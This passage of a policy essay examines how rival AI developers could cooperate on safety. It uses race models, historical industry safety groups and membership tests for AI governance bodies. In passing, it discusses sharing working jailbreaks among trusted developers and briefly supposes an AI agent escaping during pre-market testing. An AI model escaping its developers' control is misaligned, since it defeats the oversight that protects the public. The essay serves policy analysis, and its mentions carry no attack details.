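Gan then supposes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories didn't change how they used their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. Instead they raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. If it cancelled 30% of the gain for the two developers in the table, sharing would still lower their total risk from 11.8% to about 8.4%. Gan's percentages describe a scenario and do not estimate the real danger, but they show that a safety improvement can have a large net benefit despite some risk compensation.

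#### Limiting damage or raising the safe level

The kind of safety work also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while the safe level of capability rises steadily. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above that level. The firms are pacing if their capabilities rise with the safe level and racing if they develop as fast as they can.

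In the simplest version, the danger above the safe level is a constant λ. Firms that start even can keep pacing only if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, λ must be at least 0.5.

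Suppose λ is 0.6, so pacing is possible. If the firms share a measure that halves the danger of going too far, λ falls to 0.3 and pacing is no longer possible, because the firms don't fear overshooting enough to hold back. If they instead share research that raises g to 0.8, pacing requires only λ ≥ 0.2, so it would remain possible even if λ fell to 0.3. In this model, research that raises the safe level supports restraint, while measures that only limit the damage can undermine it.

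A race can also reduce such research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability and draws people and AI systems into other tasks. Developers that race may therefore have less safety research to share.

### What rivals learn about one another

Some warnings also reveal how advanced the sender's models are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

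Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility. Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which adds s × e × ε/µ to its expected payoff. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra danger in that case lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and no team then has a reason to change its safety level. This level falls as the number of teams or their hostility increases.

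The next table applies their formulas to the highest hostility they consider (e = 1) and a capability range of µ = 2.

| Number of teams | Teams know nothing about capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. But the ranking can change. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both know everything. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak team that took risks is then less likely to win.

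Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe usually rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. A group that helps a follower reach the frontier could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the follower is no more careless than the others.

#### When openness helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first wins with probability

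e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 99% chance if m is 50.

When states learn each other's capability, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, this changes when the decisiveness parameter, m, reaches 6.

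They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. In contrast, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its space programme.

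In the model, the danger is greater when the loser of the contest can also cause a disaster. Each state is then less careful, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. Counting the loser's technology fits AI better than assuming that only the winner's matters, because every developer runs its own AI systems.

These two models treat the race as a single decision, so nobody can respond to what others do. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond, and openness then helps prevent a race. If each firm can see the other's progress, it can threaten to race as soon as the other does, and that threat can keep both at a safe pace. If progress stays hidden until an AI model is released, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the safe pace lasts only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough.

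AI developers watch one another continually and release many models, so the model in which developers respond to one another probably fits their situation better. The older results would be more relevant if a company believed one more advance would settle the race. Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI is.

### Measures that cost speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every increase in safety reduces performance. In practice, fixing a jailbreak barely slows a developer down, while running a long pre-release test can make it lose its lead unless its rivals run the test too.

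Gan calculates how much less willing a laboratory is to accept such a delay when it decides alone. Delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which for small risks is roughly the chance of catastrophe. Let V be the reduction from one more month. A rule that binds every laboratory makes the month worthwhile for them as a group if V ≥ r, where r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A laboratory that decides alone accepts the month only if

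V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The term Nr is larger than r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The rest of the formula is the prize it might lose to a rival.

With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a common rule accepts a month if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory deciding alone would need a reduction of about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the prize. This result partly follows from the value of κ, which Gan chose so that the model would reproduce a fast race.

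Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Its rivals may slow down or speed up in response. With three laboratories, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without it, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that causes every player the same loss. That loss cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying, so even an enormous one deters nobody. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that a high enough danger rules out constant racing. The results may differ because, in their model, a leader that pauses lowers the danger for as long as it stays ahead.

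#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made its restraint depend on its rivals in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

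Mengesha describes a related provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. He approves of stating such conditions openly but points out that this one relaxes a commitment.

If every developer adopted the same rule on pausing, only a clear leader would pause, and in a close race nobody would. Anthropic's change means that outsiders' conduct now affects when one of the most safety-minded developers will stop. It does not prove that Anthropic would have kept its old pledge if its rivals had made one too, because a company that wants to continue can always cite a competitor as its reason.

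#### Audits and open research

The White House Accord does not solve this problem, because it sets no limit on speed. Gan generously assumes that it leads every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The laboratories respond by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule on pace would lower it to 4.1%.

Gan finds one arrangement that would slow the race without any limit. If all laboratories published their capability research immediately, none could get ahead and each would have to weigh the full danger of its own work. Any delay in publishing would bring back part of the race, and publishing would also give foreign rivals the findings. Gan's model covers loss of control over AI but not misuse, so it leaves out what attackers could do with the research.

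### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

An agreement on pace also needs a limit, and developers disagree about where the danger begins. Barrett, who applied the weakest-link and best-shot rules to relations between states, studied this problem in the laboratory with the economist Astrid Dannenberg. Groups of students played a game modelled on climate change, in which each player could pay some of their money into a common fund. If the fund fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group suffered a loss.

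Cooperation collapsed when players did not know exactly where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate. Mengesha applies the result to AI and explains that uncertainty makes each player doubt the others will act, which weakens the reason to act alone.

An invented game shows why knowing the exact threshold matters. Ten players each lose $30 if their shared fund is below $100. If nine of them pay $10 each, the tenth will pay too, because keeping her $10 would cost her $30. But if the threshold could be anywhere from $50 to $150, with equal probability, her $10 would raise the fund from $90 to $100 and lower the chance of a loss only from 60% to 50%. That reduction is worth $3 to her, so she keeps her money, and the others have the same reason to keep theirs. Yet if all ten paid $15, the fund would reach $150 and each would be certain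 to avoid the $30 loss.

Reducing the uncertainty, even without eliminating it, can make cooperation worthwhile again. If better evidence showed that the threshold was between $95 and $105, each extra dollar within that range would lower the chance of a loss by ten percentage points, which is worth $3 to the person who pays it. Sharing test results could likewise encourage cooperation on AI by narrowing the disagreement about which capabilities are dangerous. It would help most if developers then agreed on a specific limit, such as a test score above which nobody releases a model without further safeguards.

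Student groups illustrate this incentive reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to how often companies or governments would cooperate. Students play for small sums, usually as equals, and have little at stake after the game ends. Companies and governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and write contracts or laws with penalties, which should make cooperation easier. But a student who doesn't contribute gains only the money she keeps, while a developer that ignores a limit can also take its rivals' customers. Developers also don't know the size of the loss, and some doubt that there is a threshold at all.

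### Who should receive which measures

Safety methods that do not make models more capable can usually be shared with everyone, as can incident report formats and general advice on fixing a weakness. They cost little to use, and a hostile developer that adopts them becomes less dangerous to others. Some recipients may speed up development in response, but in Gan's model at least about two-thirds of the benefit remains. The exception is a partial safeguard for something that developers still consider too dangerous to release. A group could hold back the safeguard until it is stronger, or share it on condition that recipients pass a test before release.

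The group should share working jailbreaks, detailed test results and information about an unreleased model's abilities only with members that have shown they can keep them confidential and act on them. A careless developer could earn admission by fixing the flaws the group has already reported to it. Until then, an AI safety institute could tell the developer which flaw to fix without revealing who found it or how advanced the finder's models are. Complete secrecy about capabilities is also dangerous, as the missile race showed, so the institute might publish broad comparisons to correct exaggerated fears of falling behind.

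Long tests before release and limits on the pace of development need binding commitments from every rival close enough to take the lead. Each developer must also be able to check that the others are complying, early enough to respond before a cheat gets far ahead. Bucknall and colleagues judged methods for such checks to be among the safest areas for rivals to work on together, so a developer too hostile to be sent jailbreaks could still help design the checks. If that developer is also behind, it will want something in return for staying behind, such as the access to other discoveries that Stafford and Trager propose.

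## Small groups or large ones: the record in other fields

Three companies plan to found SAFA, six signed the White House Accord, and 38 countries have signed the agreement behind WAICO. These groups are too new to show which size works best. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, bank supervisors, exporting states and social media platforms have a longer record of forming groups to control dangers that no member could control alone. Economists and political scientists have also modelled how many members such groups should have.

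### Starting with the most willing

Research on the rational design of international institutions, a branch of political science, separates the actors who matter to a problem from the members of a group. Technology and geography largely decide who matters, but founders decide who joins. The theory offers three conjectures about their choice:

- Founders admit fewer members when each would gain a lot by cheating. If one of three countries keeps breaking a treaty, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it.
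- They also admit fewer when they cannot tell who means to comply. A demanding entry test helps, because a country that plans to cheat will seldom pay to pass it. NATO, for example, expects candidates to bring their armed forces up to an agreed level.
- They admit more when they worry about who gains most. Between two rivals, one's advantage is the other's loss, but in a large group a single rival's gain matters less and members can strike more bargains.

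These conjectures conflict when applied to a limit on the pace of AI. Members would gain a lot by cheating, which favours a small group, but the United States and China also fear each other's relative gains, which favours a large one. The conjectures also predict what self-interested founders will do, and a group that suits its founders may exclude actors who pose much of the danger.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others gradually. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified model in which eleven states pollute the same water and each prefers a different level of pollution. Members vote on a single limit, which ends up at the level the middle member prefers.

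Suppose the preferred levels run from 1 to 11, and states already below the limit stay where they are.

| Treaty | Limit | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66 |
| All eleven states join at once | 6 | 51 |
| Only the five cleanest join | 3 | 63 |
| The five cleanest join, and the rest later accept their limit | 3 | 30 |

The small treaty has the stricter limit but at first achieves less, because the six heaviest polluters ignore it. It does better than the large treaty only if those six join later without loosening the limit. A group that starts small is therefore relying on outsiders to become more willing to join on its terms.

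This bet has some support. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small group can grow large over time. It contrasts long-lasting, narrow agreements that demand a lot with short-lived, broad ones that demand little. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups reach shallower first trade agreements because their members want different things. They do not expect the same trade-off in follow-up agreements.

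### Different duties for different members

Gilligan argues that size reduces depth only if every member has to accept the same duty. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty that can set a different level for each member.

| Treaty | Pollution from the four | Pollution from the fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
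| None | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The four only | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| All five | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Including the heaviest polluter makes the other four cut more. They benefit from its reduction of about a third, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts and they will still prefer the treaty to no treaty.

However, the fifth state would be better off if the others made a treaty without it. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties can usually take effect without every relevant state. The Montreal Protocol came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered.

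AI groups could also vary their members' duties. A leading developer might admit permanent evaluators, an open-weight developer might complete extra tests before publishing a model, and a chip supplier might report unusually large orders. Varied duties would work less well for maintaining a minimum level of safety, which is a weakest-link problem. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, add that depth has several dimensions. An agreement can therefore be strict about reporting and lenient about release, and the number of members may affect the two differently.

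### Penalties for staying out

A country can still enjoy the benefits of a treaty without joining it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates how much this free riding weakens climate policy. If the world had ten countries of equal size, each would receive a tenth of the benefit of its own emissions cuts, so a country acting alone would set its carbon price at a tenth of the best level for the world. With countries' actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of that level.

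Voluntary groups help very little. Suppose each unit a country cuts is worth $1 to every country, and cutting q units costs the country q²/2 dollars. Acting alone, each country cuts 1 unit. In a group of m countries that maximises its members' joint benefit, each cuts m units, so a member receives m² dollars from the group's cuts, pays m²/2 and keeps m²/2. If it leaves, the remaining members cut only m − 1 units each and it keeps (m − 1)² + ½ dollars, which is more than it keeps by staying if the group has more than three members.

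- With two members, staying is worth $2 and leaving $1.50.
- With three, both are worth $4.50.
- With four, staying is worth $8 and leaving $9.50, so the group falls apart.

In Nordhaus's version with identical countries, stable groups likewise have only two or three members, however many countries there are.

He therefore proposes a club that charges a tariff on all imports from non-members. The club must produce a shared benefit, leave each member better off, be able to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and be stable enough that no member wants to leave. If the carbon price is $25 a ton and all other high-income countries have joined, joining a club without a tariff costs the United States $8.2 billion a year compared with staying out. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

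Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Tariff and result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% secures all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% secures all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures nearly all |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

A club can also ask for too much. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions would rather face the tariffs than bear the cost of complying. The tariffs are also a weak penalty when few countries are left to impose them.

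Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is hard to accept for AI after the United States threatened tariffs over digital rules. His results still support using market access to secure tests and audits rather than to secure a slowdown. In climate policy, the European Union has chosen a narrower penalty than a tariff on everything an outsider sells. *Trade Policy as Climate Policy* describes the EU's plan for a border charge based on the carbon content of goods such as cement and steel. The EU's AI Act is closer to this approach because it sets conditions on the model a company wants to sell.

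Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to the climate club, made up of countries that must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. First-tier countries then cut more, because each increase in their own price also raises the second tier's. In his results, the stable first tier contains only the United States and the EU. The arrangement cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would by acting separately, but only a third as much as would be best for the world. Two large actors can therefore achieve a lot if others have a strong reason to follow.

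### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened the future of every American reactor. The utilities that owned the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the utilities supported INPO because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how self-regulation then helped transform safety at American plants.

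The utilities also shared a financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor operators must contribute. Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, calls this a "suicide pact". He says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary mainly in theory.

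Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO (27 members in the NRC's report). Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant. According to slides on INPO published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it in its first five years, and it responded by demanding more accountability. Its reports are confidential, but it can take a problem to the utility's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because of insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry. He also stresses its exclusive focus on nuclear safety and its independence from its members and the regulator.

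INPO and the NRC can reinforce each other, as they did at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC used its legal power to shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then used its standing with the owner's board to tell it that the problem extended to senior management, and the company's top executives left.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during INPO's first decade, but it is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because the NRC was tightening its own rules at the time and every utility had joined, so nobody could compare members with non-members. Peer review can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

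Other industries have tried to borrow the model. Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance. They credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives, but conclude that only some of its methods would transfer. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to work alongside strong federal regulation. The oil industry founded a safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation.

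Competition makes INPO harder to copy for AI. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so one could help another run a safer plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and under a similar scheme they would inspect one another's unreleased products. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor could reduce that problem, although INPO depends on experts lent by its members.

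INPO's history also shows that companies' sense of a shared fate can weaken over time. Camacho writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups have been reluctant to join. Companies that entered the industry long after Three Mile Island may see less reason to act on its lessons, and the same could happen with AI companies founded after the incidents of 2026.

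### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the American trade association adopted a few years later. *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Webb, records that Jean Bélanger, who headed the Canadian association, feared that a mistake by a single paint or plating company would get the whole industry "tarred by the same brush".

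The American chemical industry's trade association required its members to accept the code. Its nearly 200 members produced about 90% of the country's basic chemicals. A company could avoid the code by staying out, and Nash observes that non-members still enjoy many of an association's benefits, including the results of its lobbying. She says associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries the public distrusts, where improving the industry's reputation is worth the effort.

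In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used plants' reported releases of toxic chemicals to compare the programme's members with non-members over about a decade. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In several later estimates for individual plants, members' plants raised the toxicity-weighted intensity of their air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants, at a time when the average plant was reducing it by 6% a year.

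Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways such a programme can fail. The companies with most to hide may be the keenest to join (adverse selection), members may relax once the group's good name protects them (moral hazard), and companies may free ride on one another. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

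The industry as a whole did become cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). If the industry had compared its pollution before and after Responsible Care, it might therefore have credited the programme with progress the programme did not cause. The association replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

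Responsible Care is the least encouraging precedent for the White House Accord, which also has no penalties for breaking its promises. The Accord does require external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, and its six signatories are much easier to monitor than almost two hundred chemical companies. To learn whether the Accord works, researchers would need to compare signatories with developers that did not sign, such as Mistral, using the same measure of safety incidents. If incidents fell equally in both groups, there would be little reason to credit the Accord.

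### The Basel Committee and its rules for banks

In 1974 the West German bank Herstatt failed without making payments it owed to banks in other countries. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by founding what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. They restricted it to officials from a dozen countries because those countries were home to most of the large international banks. In 1988 the committee agreed that such banks should hold capital, a cushion against losses, of at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets.

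The Basel Committee cannot make law, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its bank capital standard. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard and considered applying it to foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York or London, which gave Japan and the other members a strong reason to negotiate a common rule. Governments outside the committee copied the committee's standard partly because market participants might distrust banks that did not meet it.

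The Basel Committee's banking rules were widely adopted but flawed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they let banks hold little capital against some mortgage-based securities that later lost much of their value. Countries outside the committee had adopted standards they had no vote on, and large emerging economies wanted a say. The committee admitted China, India, Brazil and other countries in 2009, and now has members from 28 jurisdictions. It also began grading how closely members follow its rules. In 2014 it judged the EU, home to several founding members, materially non-compliant.

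The nearest equivalent in AI is the network of safety institutes, which is also small and technical. But Basel's members supervise banks and can usually enforce what they agree, while most institutes can only publish advice. The EU's AI Office is an exception, since the Commission can fine developers. A safety standard, along with any early mistakes in it, could spread from a few countries in the same way if developers had to meet it to sell to American and European customers.

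### Nuclear suppliers and the right to refuse a sale

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven countries able to export nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on conditions for sales. They included the Soviet Union, even though it was the main military rival of most of the others. Membership depended on the ability to supply, because a buyer could get around the conditions by turning to any supplier that ignored them.

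The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. A candidate should be able to supply nuclear-related goods, apply the group's guidelines and support efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and every existing member must agree to admit it. The group has made nuclear technology harder to buy, but it has often reacted late. After publishing its guidelines in 1978, it did not meet for more than a decade. It extended its controls to goods with both civilian and nuclear uses only after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

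New suppliers have caused further problems. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network that arranged for parts to be made in countries outside the group, such as Malaysia. The group also admits new members only by unanimous agreement, which has kept India out despite its growing nuclear industry. India applied in 2016, but China and some other members objected, partly because India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

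A supplier group would fit advanced chips better than finished AI models. By Belfield's figures, even fewer companies can make key parts of these chips than can make controlled nuclear goods, and exporters can count chips at the border. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the group has no further sale to refuse. The Soviet Union's participation in the nuclear group is encouraging for cooperation with China, but both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China may agree just as readily that terrorists should not have a dangerous model, but still disagree about which country should lead.

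### Platforms that share fingerprints of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, the kind of digital fingerprint that Anthropic uses in its list of software flaws. When one platform removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other platforms compare new uploads with the hash, so they can find copies without exchanging the video.

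The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 showed the value and limits of this method. The attacker broadcast the killings on Facebook, which said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, most of them during upload. People kept editing the video to avoid detection, so Facebook shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions. The website 8chan, where the attacker had announced the broadcast, was not a member of GIFCT. GIFCT later became an independent organisation with its own staff and an emergency procedure.

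Members must ban terrorist content, respond to reports of it, publish transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with the industry, can help smaller platforms meet these conditions. The conditions keep out platforms that might misuse the database, but also those that welcome extremists. The founders' influence over GIFCT's board drew criticism. In 2020, human rights organisations complained that outsiders could not inspect the database to see whether it included news reports or evidence of war crimes. If one platform wrongly labels such material as terrorist content, others may remove it too.

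AI developers could share hashes of known jailbreaks in a similar way, but attackers can rewrite a request even more easily than edit a video. Developers would so need to share a description of the method, which would do more harm than a hash if it leaked. GIFCT's help for small platforms is easier to copy. The Frontier Model Forum could offer developers that fail its entry test a list of missing safeguards and an expert to help put them in place.

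### Which conditions hold for AI

The five groups differ on four conditions that help explain their results.

| Group | Shared fate | Outside sanctions | Number able to cause the harm | Entry for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong | Regulator and insurers | Few | Expected of every operator |
| Responsible Care | Mainly reputation | Weak at first | Many | Through the trade association |
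| Basel Committee | Strong among international banks | National regulators and market access | Moderate | Countries could adopt the rules before joining |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | A common interest in preventing new nuclear states | Members' export laws | Few at first, more later | Any member can object |
| GIFCT | Mainly reputation | Some national laws | Many | An entry test, with help for small platforms |

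Five cases are too few to prove that these conditions cause success, and all of the groups formed after a disaster or under public pressure. The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care is still informative. Both relied on industry leaders who believed that one company's failure would hurt everyone, but INPO also had a regulator and insurers behind it.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of actors also matters. Suppose a safety improvement costs a company $5 million and is worth $100 million to its whole industry, divided equally. Among 197 chemical companies, each receives about $0.5 million, so none has a reason to pay. Among INPO's 27 members, each receives $3.7 million, which is still too little without outside pressure. Among six AI developers, each receives $16.7 million, so any of them would pay if it could not count on another to do it.

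AI developers meet this condition only while a capability is new. Few companies can build the most capable models, but if open-weight developers catch up within four to seven months, the number of companies able to cause a given kind of harm will soon grow. The White House Accord may suit the first few months of a new danger and resemble Responsible Care after that.

Amodei and others who want to slow down together believe that a catastrophe at one AI company would harm them all, while Zuckerberg holds each company responsible for its own products. His view may better describe developers' incentives when an accident falls short of a catastrophe, because a careful developer can win customers from a rival that has just had one. A government could change those incentives with a law modeled on Price-Anderson. If every large developer had to help pay for damage beyond what the responsible company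 could cover, each would want inspections of the others. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones, and the law would need to apply to foreign companies that sell in the country.

European law provides outside sanctions, which the Accord lacks. Insurers have so far put less pressure on AI developers than on nuclear operators. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, which would leave them no reason to inspect the risks they exclude.

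The last condition, a way in for newcomers, is the easiest for AI groups to meet because it needs no new law. The Frontier Model Forum requires a strong commitment to safety, but its founding announcement did not say how an applicant could prove it. Basel shows that outsiders can adopt a standard before they have a seat. A Chinese or European developer could follow the Forum's published methods, let an outside tester check the results and then apply. The group would need to set the passing result in advance, so that one member could not keep a qualified rival out indefinitely, as can happen in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

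## How membership rules can follow a technology that moves fast and has no fixed place

INPO's inspectors can find every reactor they have to grade, because a reactor takes years to build and stays where it was built. By contrast, an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The group of leading AI developers also changes faster than the group of nuclear utilities. A group that shares AI safety measures therefore needs a membership test that doesn't depend on location and a way to keep its member list current.

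### Why territory is a poor test

Suppose a Californian company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, serves customers from Ireland and later publishes the parameters. Someone in Brazil downloads them and removes the safeguards, and the altered model attacks a hospital in Kenya. The United States has authority over the company, Norway over the data centre, Ireland over the servers and Brazil over the person who altered the model, but Kenya has authority over none of them. A group that admitted countries according to where developers train their models would include Norway, which may have known nothing about this model, and leave out Brazil and Kenya.

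The task-specific bodies that Hooghe and Marks describe can draw members from anywhere, but each needs a way to choose them. A body could base membership on the company, the place of training, the cloud or chip supplier, the market served, or possession of the model's weights (its parameters).

The company is the simplest choice of member, and the Frontier Model Forum uses it. A company has staff who can repair a model and an address where others can send a warning. But companies change hands, as xAI did when SpaceX bought it, and expertise moves between them, as it did when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, an American start-up, in March 2024. A company also loses control of a model once it publishes the weights.

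The place of training is harder to change, because few data centres can train a frontier model and they are difficult to hide. New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, covers any frontier model developed even partly in the state. But a developer can choose a place with more lenient rules for its next training run or divide the work among several sites.

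Chip and cloud suppliers can see large projects wherever the customer is based. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which combined export controls on chips with requirements for the largest models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. Suppliers can measure how much computing power a customer uses, but they cannot easily tell what it is for, and a customer can split a project between several suppliers. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so no independent supplier would report on its largest projects. State law mostly does not cover suppliers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York does not treat a company that only hosts or licenses other developers' models as a frontier developer.

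The European Union's AI Act covers developers based on the market they serve, so it can reach foreign ones. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, the Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it can miss an agent that escapes during a test.

Holding a model's weights is the membership test most closely tied to the power to cause harm, because anyone who holds them can run, alter or leak the model. The test suits an unreleased model held only by its developer and perhaps a cloud company, since a group could ask each holder to meet the same security standard. It fails for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.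 A group that included everyone with access to last year's capabilities would therefore have to admit anyone who owns such a card.

A law is harder to avoid when it combines several tests for which developers it covers. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that trains elsewhere is still covered if it serves New Yorkers. But combining tests also means that several governments will claim jurisdiction over the same developer. California and New York both plan for this by letting a developer meet its incident reporting duties under an equivalent federal rule that state officials have approved.

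### Compute, revenue and capability

A group must also decide whether a developer is important enough to include, wherever that developer is based. Lawmakers have mostly judged this by the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | How the test can change |
|---|---|---|---|
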